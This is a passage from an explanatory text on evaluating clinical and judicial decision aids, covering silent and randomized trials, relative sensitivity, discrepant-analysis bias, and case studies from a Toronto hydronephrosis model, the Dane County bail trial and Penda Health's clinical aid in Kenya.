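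Statisticians call this a paired screen-positive design. Everyone gets both tests, and only people who are positive on at least one go on to the reference standard. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* discusses a variant for expensive or unpleasant tests, in which most participants take only one test but the study needs about twice as many people. Running software on one more patient costs almost nothing, so the department has no reason to use this variant.

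### Comparing the nurses with the aid

Suppose the trial runs for a year, the department sees 10,000 patients, and the flag counts match those in the old records. The reviewers' verdicts fill in the row that was blank.

| | Patients | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Only the nurses flagged | 300 | 40 | 260 |
| Only the aid flagged | 500 | 80 | 420 |
| Neither flagged | 8,700 | unknown | unknown |

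The nurses found 240 sick patients and raised 560 false alarms. The aid found 280 and raised 720. Write *N* for the total number of sick patients, which is still unknown:

- nurses' sensitivity = 240 / *N*
- aid's sensitivity = 280 / *N*
- relative sensitivity = (280 / *N*) / (240 / *N*) = 280 / 240 = 1.17

The total cancels because it is the same for both. The false positive rates behave the same way, since both have the number of healthy patients, 10,000 − *N*, underneath:

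- relative false positive rate = 720 / 560 = 1.29

The aid would find 17% more sick patients than the nurses do and raise 29% more false alarms, whether 320 patients were sick or 3,000. The number of sick patients would not cancel out if the department compared this year's aid with last year's nurses, because that number could differ between the two groups of patients. Schatzkin, Connor and Taylor set out this approach in 1987 for screening programs that cannot send everyone for a biopsy.

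The aid finds 40 more cases than the nurses and raises 160 more false alarms, or four extra false alarms per extra case. These are increases of 17% and 29%, but the percentages can't be compared directly because they start from different bases. Although the aid makes 120 fewer correct decisions than the nurses, it is worth using for anyone who would accept nine false alarms to find one more case.

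Unlike the two ratios, the figure of four extra false alarms per extra case does not carry over to other places. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, point out that it depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a neighboring department has half as many sick patients, and its nurses and the aid have the same sensitivities and false positive rates as here. The aid would find only 20 extra cases but still raise slightly more than 160 extra false alarms, or about eight per extra case.

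The difference in cases found could also be luck. Schatzkin and colleagues show that McNemar's test, an old method for paired data, can check this. It uses only the 120 sick patients whom one side found and the other missed. If the nurses and the aid were equally good at finding sick patients, each of the 120 would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like the toss of a coin, and the expected split would be 60 to 60. The test statistic is

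(80 − 40)² / (80 + 40) = 13.3

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In 120 tosses, a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 80 to 40 less than once in 2,000 attempts, so the aid's higher sensitivity is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval for the relative sensitivity runs from 1.07 to 1.27. After only three months at the same rates, it would have run from 0.99 to 1.38, and the department could not have ruled out that the aid was no better than the existing process.

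The cost per extra case is harder to estimate precisely because it is the ratio of two uncertain differences. Chock and colleagues derive a confidence interval for this ratio. Fieller's method, a standard one for ratios, gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 9.0 here, so the aid only just meets the department's exchange rate of nine. A second year with identical results would narrow the range to between 2.6 and 6.7.

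All these figures are for the aid alone, but the department intends to give it to nurses. The silent trial shows that if nurses kept flagging everyone they flag now and also acted on every alert, they would find 80 more cases and raise 420 more false alarms, or 5.25 for each additional case. They could find at most those 80 additional cases, provided the alerts did not prompt them to notice anyone else. The department would need a live test to learn how close nurses would come to 80, because nobody sees the alerts in a silent trial.

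### Estimating the cases that both missed

The ratios are enough to choose between the nurses and the aid, but managers may also want to know how good their nurses are. That requires *N*, and the unknown part of *N* is the number of sick patients among the 8,700 whom neither flagged.

Capture–recapture offers a cheap estimate. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and catch a second batch, and the share of marked fish in the second batch estimates the share of the pond they caught the first time. In the department, the nurses' 240 cases are the marked fish. Of the 280 sick patients the aid found, the nurses had found 200, or 71%. If the aid's cases are a fair sample of all the sick patients, the nurses find 71% of all of them, so

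*N* = 240 × 280 / 200 = 336

The nurses and the aid together found 320 patients, so this estimate implies that they both missed only 16.

Goldberg adapted capture–recapture to medical screening and illustrated it with data from a breast cancer program, where long-term follow-up supported the method. Capture–recapture requires at least two independent ways of detecting the disease. In the department, this means the nurses must be as likely to find a sick patient the aid misses as any other sick patient. That is doubtful, because the nurses and the aid both look at vital signs, so both will tend to miss sick patients whose vital signs are normal. When that happens, the method underestimates the number of sick patients and overestimates the sensitivity of both the nurses and the aid.

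Alonzo and Pepe's *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (1998) gives an extreme example in which three tests all detect the same 80% of infections. Anyone who compared the results would see perfect overlap and conclude that the tests had missed nobody. The results would not reveal the mistake, because infected people missed by all three tests would look the same as healthy people.

To find out, someone has to check patients whom neither side flagged. If reviewers check a random 1,000 of the 8,700 and find 10 who were sick, the estimate for all 8,700 is 87, which brings the estimated total to 200 + 40 + 80 + 87 = 407.

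| How the department treats the 8,700 | Missed by both | Total sick | Nurses' sensitivity | Aid's sensitivity | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that all were healthy | 0 | 320 | 75% | 88% | 1.17 |
| Uses capture–recapture | 16 | 336 | 71% | 83% | 1.17 |
| Checks 1,000 of them | 87 | 407 | 59% | 69% | 1.17 |

If the capture–recapture estimate had been right, the 1,000 files would have contained about two sick patients. Finding ten is strong evidence that the nurses and the aid miss the same people more often than they would if their misses were independent. The new estimate of the nurses' sensitivity matches the 59% from the review of last year's files. The last column does not change, because the additional cases enter the calculation of both sensitivities.

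The sample's ten cases in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%, which would mean that between 42 and 160 patients were missed by both the nurses and the aid. The nurses' sensitivity is therefore between 50% and 66%, and the aid's between 58% and 77%. Although these ranges overlap, the aid's sensitivity is 1.17 times the nurses' for any value of *N*, because *N* is the same in both.

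As in the review of old files, small error rates among the reviewers can badly distort the absolute figures but barely affect the ratio. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of healthy patients sick, those errors alone could account for all ten cases in the sample of 1,000. Among flagged patients, the same error rate would account for only about ten of the 320 confirmed cases, and correcting for it would change the relative sensitivity from 1.17 to 1.16. The department can therefore state the ratio with more confidence than either sensitivity.

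### Why checking only the disagreements flatters a new aid

A department short of reviewers may re-examine only the 800 patients on whom the nurses and the aid disagree, and assume that both are right about the rest. Researchers who evaluate laboratory tests call this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution.

Reviewing only the patients on whom the nurses and the aid disagreed would mean counting as sick all 500 patients whom both flagged, although 300 were healthy, and counting as healthy all 8,700 whom neither flagged, although about 87 were sick. The reviewers would find another 40 sick patients among those flagged only by the nurses and 80 among those flagged only by the aid. The aid's sensitivity would then appear to be 580 out of 620, or 94%, when the better estimate is 69%.

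The procedure can raise the new aid's score but cannot lower it. Before the re-examination, an analyst who took the nurses' decisions as correct would have given the aid a sensitivity of 500 out of 800, or 63%. The reviewers look only at cases that this analyst would have counted as the aid's errors. An error becomes a success if they side with the aid and remains an error if they side with the nurses.

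Alonzo and Pepe show the effect with data from 324 people tested for chlamydia at clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test was an immunoassay, and the established one was cell culture, which rarely gives a false positive but misses some infections. Researchers used a third method, PCR, which detects the bacterium's DNA, to settle doubtful cases.

| How the analyst decides who was infected | Infected | Found by the new test | New test's sensitivity |
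|---|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 23 | 20 | 87.0% |
| Culture, with PCR for the 10 disagreements only | 26 | 24 | 92.3% |
| Positive on either culture or PCR | 29 | 24 | 82.8% |

Discrepant analysis raised the new test's sensitivity by five points from its original value, to 92.3%. Running PCR on everyone with a negative culture instead lowered it by four points, to 82.8%, largely because PCR found two infections among the 294 people who were negative on both other tests. Three people account for the whole gap between the two estimates, so the example shows the direction of the bias better than its usual size. The estimate also depends heavily on infections that neither of the other tests detected. If PCR had found nine infections among the 294, the new test's sensitivity would have been 67%.

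The FDA's 2003 draft guidance on diagnostic tests has an invented example in which each patient's true condition is known. A new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%, but both are wrong on seven of those. Resolving the nine disagreements with a perfect test raises the apparent agreement to 99.5%. The new test then seems to catch 45 of 46 sick patients, or 98%, but it actually catches 44 of 51, or 86%. Settling the disagreements by coin toss would also improve the apparent agreement, according to the draft.

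Re-examining only the disagreements is still useful for some comparisons. The 800 disagreements are enough to calculate the 40 extra cases, the 160 extra false alarms, the ratio of four extra false alarms per extra case, and McNemar's test. Relative sensitivity also requires the number of sick patients among the 500 whom both flagged. Doctors in this department already examine everyone the nurses flag, so the additional work is examining the 500 patients whom only the aid flagged and the sample of 1,000 whom neither flagged.

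### Silent trials in hospitals

Kwong and colleagues' trial shows what silent running can catch. Their model uses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, to predict which kidneys will need surgery. Most cases resolve on their own, but families go through years of repeated scans and sometimes painful tests before they know whether theirs will. On old images set aside for testing, the model had an AUC of 0.90. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery higher than one that did not, so guessing would give 0.50.

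The aid scored 0.50 in the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020. It flagged all 523 scans at the threshold the team had set to catch 90% of the kidneys needing surgery, so in ordinary use it would have marked every infant as likely to need an operation.

The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The problem was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the two sets looked different even after the same processing. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before feeding them in, the AUC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on the old and new data together and ran it on a second set of new patients, where its AUC was 0.91.

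Testing on the developers' stored images could not have revealed this fault, because it arose from how the hospital delivered images to the model. The second trial was also essential because the researchers had used the first set of patients to find and fix the problem, so a good score on that set would have proved little. The threshold was still off target. It was meant to catch 90% of kidneys needing surgery but caught 97%, with the trade-off that it also flagged 46% of those that surgeons did not operate on. In the second trial, that meant about 290 false alarms for 73 true cases.

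The results are probably less precise than reported, because the 711 scans in the second trial came from 202 patients and the researchers treated repeated scans of the same kidney as independent. They also checked the model's performance for boys and girls, left and right kidneys, different machines and different postal areas, which is easy to do in a silent trial. The model caught all six scans of girls' kidneys that needed surgery, but with so few scans, the true detection rate could be as low as 54% even if all six were independent.

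For a department that wants a baseline, a more important limitation is that the trial could not compare the model with clinicians. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons eventually operated on it, and they acknowledge that this depends on surgeons' judgment and families' preferences. The trial would therefore count an unnecessary operation as a true case of obstruction, and would score the model as wrong if it correctly advised against operating.

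Trials with this gap seem to be common. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health*, screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that met its criteria. The great majority reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked the aid's output against patients' true clinical status, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. Most of the 75 therefore probably cannot show a hospital whether an aid would outperform its staff.

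Silent trials vary partly because there are no formal guidelines for them, a gap reported in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which accompanied the review. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says there that some trials relied on measures that were not clinically useful. An international group, Project CANAIRI (the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials), is writing guidance. McCradden and colleagues, who introduced the project in 2025, want silent trials to cover patients' views, fairness between local groups of patients and fit with the workflow, as well as accuracy.

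Kwong and colleagues' trial shows how easily a hospital can gather some of this. They timed the software, which gave a prediction in under a minute, and asked families for their views. Of the 44 who replied, 68% supported using AI in their child's care, and some of the others feared that it would replace conversations with the doctor.

McCradden, who leads CANAIRI and co-authored the Toronto paper, would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. The Toronto result strongly supports this, because a hospital that skipped the trial would have deployed a model no better than guessing. But a rule that required only an AUC on local patients would leave the existing process unmeasured. The staff's decisions are already in the records, so the guidance could recommend that hospitals score them against the same reference standard as the aid. Most of the work is in the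 follow-up, and a trial that does it properly for the aid has already done most of what is needed to score the staff.

### When care changes the outcome

A silent trial doesn't change patients' care, but that care affects how reviewers judge the flags. Only the nurses' flags lead to treatment, because the aid's are hidden. If early treatment can stop the condition, some patients the nurses flagged will recover before anyone confirms what they had, and reviewers will count those flags as false alarms. A similar patient whom only the aid flagged gets sicker, and reviewers count that flag as correct.

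A fairly small number of such patients could change the result. Suppose treatment hid the illness of 30 patients whom both flagged and 20 whom only the nurses flagged. The true counts would be 230 found by both, 60 by the nurses alone and 80 by the aid alone. The relative sensitivity would drop from 1.17 to 310/290, or 1.07, and the difference between 80 and 60 would no longer be significant on McNemar's test. The department can guard against this by choosing a reference standard that treatment does not affect, such as a blood sample taken on arrival, which the laboratory can analyze later for everyone flagged.

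Silent running avoids the selective labels problem only where reviewers can establish the condition of patients the nurses did not flag. A court that ran a risk score silently would still not learn how the defendants its judges jailed would have behaved if released, so it would have to rely on bounds or on comparisons between lenient and strict judges.

### Withholding a warning from a patient in danger

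A silent trial is less risky than putting an untested aid in front of staff. Kwong and colleagues describe it as a minimal-risk environment, and McCradden calls it low-risk. But in the department's trial, the aid flagged 80 sick patients whom the nurses had passed over, and nobody acted on the flags. Some of those patients may have come to harm that an earlier examination would have prevented.

The argument for hiding the flags is that nobody knew at the time which ones were right. Of the 500 patients whom only the aid flagged, 420 were healthy. Acting on every flag would have increased urgent reviews from 800 to 1,300 and made other patients wait longer, with no evidence yet that the extra examinations were worthwhile. An unproven warning may be worthless, as with the Toronto model, which flagged every scan. Patients in a silent trial also receive the same care they would have received without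 the aid.

That defense covers an unproven score, but not a reviewer's medical finding about a particular patient. A reviewer who sees in a file that someone at home has a dangerous, untreated illness should tell that person's doctor immediately. The department can still count the nurse's decision as a miss, because it is already on record. But it can no longer use later deterioration or death to compare the two processes, because the trial has changed what happens to these patients.

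Reviewers need to read files every few days, because if they save them all for the end of the year, they will learn that a patient was in danger only when it is too late to help. Frequent review takes more staff time and carries some risk that the nurses will learn the results, so whoever reports a finding should not mention whether the aid had flagged the patient.

Some departments may want to pass on the most extreme scores as they occur. The nurse could record a decision first, and the software could then alert a senior doctor if the score is far above the normal threshold. The department could still compare the nurse's triage decisions with the software's, since both are recorded before anyone intervenes. But nurses who learn that a doctor is catching their misses may become more or less careful, and the baseline would no longer describe the original process. The department also needs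 some evidence that extreme scores are reliable, which the run on last year's records can provide. An ethics committee should approve whichever rule the department adopts before the first patient enters the trial.

Hiding the aid's flags becomes harder to justify as evidence accumulates. At the start, the department has no good reason to think the flags would help anyone. After a year in which the aid found 80 cases that the nurses missed and the nurses found 40 that the aid missed, managers who keep the flags hidden while they plan what to do next are probably withholding something useful. They should therefore have a live test designed and staffed before the silent trial ends.

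## Testing the aid in live use

The silent trial could not measure how many of the aid's 80 extra cases the emergency department's nurses would find if they saw its alerts. The department can find out only by showing the nurses the alerts. If it shows alerts for every patient, it will no longer know what the nurses would have done alone, so it should show alerts for a random half of patients.

### Letting chance decide which patients get the aid

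The software scores every patient on arrival, and a random number determines whether the nurse sees the result. Nurses make the decision in both groups, and doctors examine everyone the nurses flag, as they do now. After a year, each group has about 5,000 patients.

The unaided group is the baseline. It covers the same months as the aided group, and the same doctors check the flags in both, so a bad winter or a change of staff affects both groups alike. A department that has never measured its existing process does not have to do so before the trial, because the trial measures both that process and the effect of adding the aid.

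The two groups should contain nearly the same number of sick patients, so the unknown total cancels as it did in the silent trial. Suppose the nurses act on half of the alerts for patients they would otherwise have passed over. In a year, they would find about 120 sick patients without the aid and 140 with it. The relative sensitivity of the aided process is 140/120, or about 1.17.

### A randomized trial in a bail court

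Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment in real hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Soon after an arrest, a judge either releases the person on a signature bond, a promise to return to court, or sets cash bail, which the person must pay to get out. The score uses criminal history, the current charge and age to rate the risks of a missed court date and of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, with a separate warning for violence. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

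*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a clerk gave each new case the next number in sequence. Court staff calculated the score for every case but printed it for the judge only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see which number was coming, so they could not steer a defendant into either group.

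The table uses their interim counts, which cover each person's first case in the trial.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

### Why the unknown errors cancel

If a judge gives a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, the court can see the mistake, a false negative. It can't see a false positive, where the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, because no one observes what that person would have done on a signature bond (the selective labels problem). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) proved in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a randomized trial can still measure how an aid changes the rates of both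 errors.

Let *H* be the share of defendants who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Each of them received either a signature bond, which was correct (a true negative), or cash bail, which was needless (a false positive). So in each group

false positives = *H* − true negatives

The records do not contain *H*, but random allocation makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Subtracting one group from the other therefore removes it:

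change in false positives = −(change in true negatives)

In the table, true negatives rose from 52.4% to 53.1% of cases, so needless bail fell by 0.7 percentage points, whatever the value of *H*. False negatives fell by 1.1 points. The share of wrong decisions was 1.7 points lower when judges saw the score, but the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so this is no evidence of a real improvement.

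Anywhere from none to all of the cash bail decisions could have been needless, so the unaided judge was wrong in somewhere between 22% and 48% of cases. The trial measures how much the aid changes the error rate but not the error rate itself, much as the silent trial measured relative sensitivity.

The two errors need not count equally. Ben-Michael and colleagues write ℓ for the harm of one false positive relative to one false negative, which makes it the inverse of the exchange rate:

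change in harm = change in false negatives − ℓ × (change in true negatives)

An exchange rate of nine corresponds to an ℓ of 1/9. In the emergency department the hidden and visible errors are reversed, because doctors see every false alarm but not the patients they miss. The number of sick patients cancels out of the comparison, so the fall in misses equals the rise in cases found.

### Where the cancellation can fail

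The proof requires random allocation and an aid that affects outcomes only through the decision. Defendants were not supposed to know whether the judge had a score, but *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that prosecutors and defense lawyers also received it. The recommendation also covered supervision as well as bail. If a score led a judge to order regular check-ins for someone who would have received a signature bond anyway, the check-ins could have changed that person's behavior without changing the decision that the analysis counts.

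The proof also assumes that giving the aid in one case does not affect any other case. A judge who sees scores for half the defendants may learn which facts raise the scores and use that knowledge in the remaining cases, which would shrink the measured difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each defendant's first case to make this assumption more credible.

This problem is more serious in the emergency department because patients share a queue. When the aid moves one patient forward, others wait longer, and about half of those others are in the unaided group. If they deteriorate while waiting, the aid will look better than it is. The shared queue can bias comparisons of waiting times or deaths more than counts of cases found.

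### What the Dane County trial found

The judge went against the score's recommendation in just over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the score influenced decisions. When the two disagreed, the score's recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error. They analyzed about 40% of the cases enrolled and present the results as an illustration of the method. They call the estimates relatively precise, but according to a power table in their *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a trial of 2,000 cases has an 82% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the error rate and only a 30% chance of detecting a 5-point change. The interim data make a large improvement unlikely but provide little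 evidence about a modest one.

The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so the researchers used bounds to compare the score with the judge, as the department did with its old records. The score alone would have set needless bail more often than the judge, and its false negatives did not differ significantly from the judge's. The judge's decisions were better if one needless bail does at least 1.78 times as much harm as one crime by a released defendant. At lower ratios the data could not show which was better. The data did not show the score to be better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100. Llama 3, a language model given the same inputs, was also harsher than the judge.

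The researchers also tested a policy of never setting cash bail, the court's equivalent of flagging nobody. This policy did better than the judge if needless cash bail is considered more than about twice as bad as a missed crime. A court that weighs the errors this way would gain more from dropping cash bail than from buying a better score.

Griffin and colleagues' final report, which covers the whole trial, found that among defendants rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not. Yet 28% of defendants committed a new crime in the group with the score and 27% in the group without it, a difference well within chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

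Griffin and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. The score may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Cash bail may also deter very few defendants. They estimate that about 5% would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either.

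If the 5% figure is right, the trial had little chance of detecting an effect on crime. A score that changed the bail decision for one defendant in ten, without targeting defendants whose behavior bail would change, would move the rate of new crime by about half a percentage point. Detecting that would take roughly 120,000 defendants in each group. The figure also weakens the accuracy measure. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, but bail would not stop most of those people from offending. They acknowledge that judging decisions by only one of the two possible outcomes is a limitation.

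According to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Dane County printed the score for every eligible defendant in custody from January 3, 2020. That was four years before the summary of the final report came out. Even so, the county has better evidence than the many courts that adopted bail scores without a trial.

### How many patients a live trial needs

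The emergency department would need a much longer trial than it expects. Its nurses find the condition in 2.4% of patients, and acting on half the aid's useful alerts would raise that to 2.8%. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% level, each group needs

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

patients, which is about 25,000. Both groups together would take five years' intake. A one-year trial would find about 120 cases against 140, and chance alone can produce a gap of 30.

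The silent trial needed about seven months to detect a difference of the same size, because the nurses and the aid judged the same patients. In a live trial, chance also determines how many sick patients are in each group. If 407 sick patients arrive in a year, one group could easily get 215 and the other 192, a difference larger than the aid's effect.

The department can recover much of the efficiency by combining the two kinds of trial. It keeps the aid running silently in the unaided group, and reviewers follow up everyone the aid flags in both groups, whether or not the nurse agreed. The comparison then covers only sick patients whom the aid flagged. In the silent trial, nurses working alone flagged 200 of the 280 such patients, or 71%. If nurses who see the alerts act on half of the remaining 80, the figure rises to 240, or 86%. Detecting that rise takes about 125 such patients in each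 group, or 11 months. This design requires more follow-up and leaves out the patients the aid did not flag, though nurses may change their behavior with them too.

False alarms accumulate much faster than extra cases found. Acting on half the alerts would add about 210 false alarms a year, and an ordinary randomized trial would detect that increase within six months. Managers who look at early results will therefore see the extra false alarms long before the benefit, and should decide beforehand not to stop the trial for that reason alone.

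Most published trials are far smaller than the department's would be. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials published up to November 2023. The median trial had 359 patients, 63% took place at a single center, and 81% reported a favorable main result. Small trials can work when the target is common, and 37 of the 86 were in gastroenterology, where many tested aids for spotting growths during an endoscopy. Those trials had a reason to avoid a paired design, because the doctor removes the growths found in the first examination. Han and colleagues warn that publication bias probably contributed to the high share of favorable results.

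### When cases cannot be randomized

Sometimes staff cannot switch between working with an aid and without it. They may learn from it, or the software may not allow it. The usual alternative is to allocate clinicians at random, but a clinician's patients share that clinician's habits, so they carry less information than the same number of patients seen by different people. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect:

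1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar results are among one clinician's patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) planned a Kenyan trial with about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. At that value, one clinician's patients can never provide more information than about 180 independent patients would, however many the clinician sees.

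This rules the design out for a single department. If ten nurses see 1,000 patients each a year, five nurses per group provide no more information than 900 independent patients would, and the trial needs 25,000. Having each nurse work some weeks with the aid and some without, in random order, would help because each nurse's aided weeks could be compared with their own unaided weeks. However, what nurses learned in an aided week would carry over into the next. Assigning whole hospitals to each group prevents nurses from learning from colleagues in the other group, but it would require many hospitals for the same reason that assigning individual nurses requires many nurses.

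A stepped rollout suits an organization that has already decided to deploy. Eight departments might start using the aid in random order, two every three months. The departments still waiting show what would have happened without it. By the end every department has the aid, so the aided results come mostly from later months. The analysis therefore has to separate the effect of the aid from anything else that changed over the same period.

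The weakest option is a before-and-after comparison with a short measured baseline. The department might find 60 patients with the condition in three autumn months, switch the aid on, and find 70 in the next three. The aid could have caused the rise, but so could the condition being a sixth more common that winter. Departments also tend to buy an aid after a bad spell, when results would probably have improved anyway.

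Before-and-after studies of bail reforms that included the Public Safety Assessment have had mixed results. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe one in which new crime fell from 20% to 15% and missed court dates from 30% to 24%, two in which more defendants were free without bail and misconduct did not change, and another in which missed court dates eventually rose. The places may really have differed, but each adopted the score as part of a larger package, so these studies can't separate the score's effect from that of the other changes.

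If a before-and-after comparison is the only option, the department should run the aid silently during the baseline period and follow up the patients it flags. It can then track the share of correctly flagged patients whom nurses also flag. A rise in the number of sick patients would not by itself change this share. Several monthly figures before and after the launch are better than one average for each period, because they show whether the share was already changing.

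### Language-model aids in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has produced some of the best evidence on language-model aids in routine care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. As an officer types notes, Penda's aid, AI Consult, sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but may then ignore it.

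Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, gave the aid to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 Penda clinics and compared 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff helped analyze the data. A panel of 108 doctors graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved the aid. Clinicians with the aid made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that those without it made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits and treatment errors in about 57%, so the study also gave Penda a baseline.

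That baseline depends heavily on the graders. When two doctors graded the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error had a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, lower than most figures for hospital record reviews. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups. But the graders saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When staff phoned patients after eight days, 3.8% of the aided group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a gap that chance could explain. Fewer than 40% of patients answered.

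Agweyu and colleagues then tested how almost the same tool affected patient outcomes. They randomly allocated 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics and followed up patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and a missed diagnosis. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the aid (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

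After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate reversed, with 23% lower odds of failure in the aided group (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The groups were uneven, with one clinic, for example, supplying 23% of the aided patients and 9% of the unaided ones. Adjusting for such differences is right, but a result whose direction depends on the adjustment is weak evidence for either conclusion. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failure, a lot to expect from an advisory tool. Detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

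Officers wrote better notes with the aid, as in the earlier study. They were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient, while the model cost about 4 cents.

Earlier use of the tool had probably already affected the trial's unaided group. A previous version had been available across Penda's clinics in 2024, and the trial opened four days after Korom and colleagues' study ended. That study found signs that clinicians learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who did not. If such learning lasts, some of the unaided officers were already better than they would have been without the tool, which would narrow the gap between the trial's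 two groups.

### Staff who know someone is watching

Nurses may take more care in a live trial, as in a silent one, because somebody is checking their decisions. If the department watches both groups equally, this does not favor either group, but it leaves the aid less to improve. Watching the aided group more closely is a bigger problem, because the effect of the extra attention then looks like an effect of the aid.

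At Penda, clinicians who could see the alerts ended almost as many visits with an unresolved red alert in the first month as clinicians who could not. Managers then tracked how often each aided clinician did this, sent coaches to those who were ignoring alerts, and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% in the aided group and stayed at about 40% in the other. Aided clinicians made 4% fewer treatment errors than the other group in the first month, a difference that chance could explain, and 13% fewer afterward.

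The study therefore compared a tool plus close supervision with neither. A clinic that bought the tool without the supervision should expect something nearer the first month's result. Supervision alone might also have reduced errors, but nobody tested that. The emergency department could separate the aid's effect from that of feedback by giving both groups the same feedback on missed patients. It can also reduce the effect of being watched by taking its results from routine records and running the trial until the novelty wears off.

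### Ignored advice and over-reliance

Staff in the same clinic can ignore good advice and follow bad advice. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, managers added no incentives to use the tool. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72%.

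An earlier study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to request the advice. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of them. The tool gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and that advice appeared, wholly or partly, in the final notes for 67 of them. When the clinician's own first notes contained a risk, the advice led the clinician to remove or reduce it in only about a fifth of cases. Follow-up found no patients harmed. The study had no comparison group without the tool, so some clinicians might have made the same mistakes without it.

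Urging staff to trust an aid more would lead them to ignore less good advice but follow more bad advice. Penda's ranking had this weakness, since clinicians could improve their position by complying with wrong alerts. The alerts did tend to track errors. Doctors who graded the notes found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert for treatment and 34% of those that ended with a green one. But the ranking rewarded agreement, while patients benefit only when clinicians can tell good advice from bad. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant evidence that seeing the score led the judge to override it in the right cases.

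People can also over-rely on an aid by treating the absence of an alert as an all-clear. The emergency department's nurses find 40 sick patients a year whom the aid does not flag. If over-reliance cut this to 20 while alerts led the nurses to 40 extra cases, the net gain would be 20. A log of alerts and responses would still show 40 extra cases, and only the comparison with unaided patients could show that the nurses were missing 20 they used to find.

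## Clinical decision support: abdominal pain, mammography and sepsis

Computers have advised doctors since the early 1970s, and researchers have studied how some of the aids that hospitals adopted turned out. Three cases are well documented: a program that diagnosed abdominal pain, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each, this section describes what people knew about unaided clinicians when hospitals adopted the aid, what later measurement showed, and which step would have revealed it sooner.

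### Abdominal pain in Leeds

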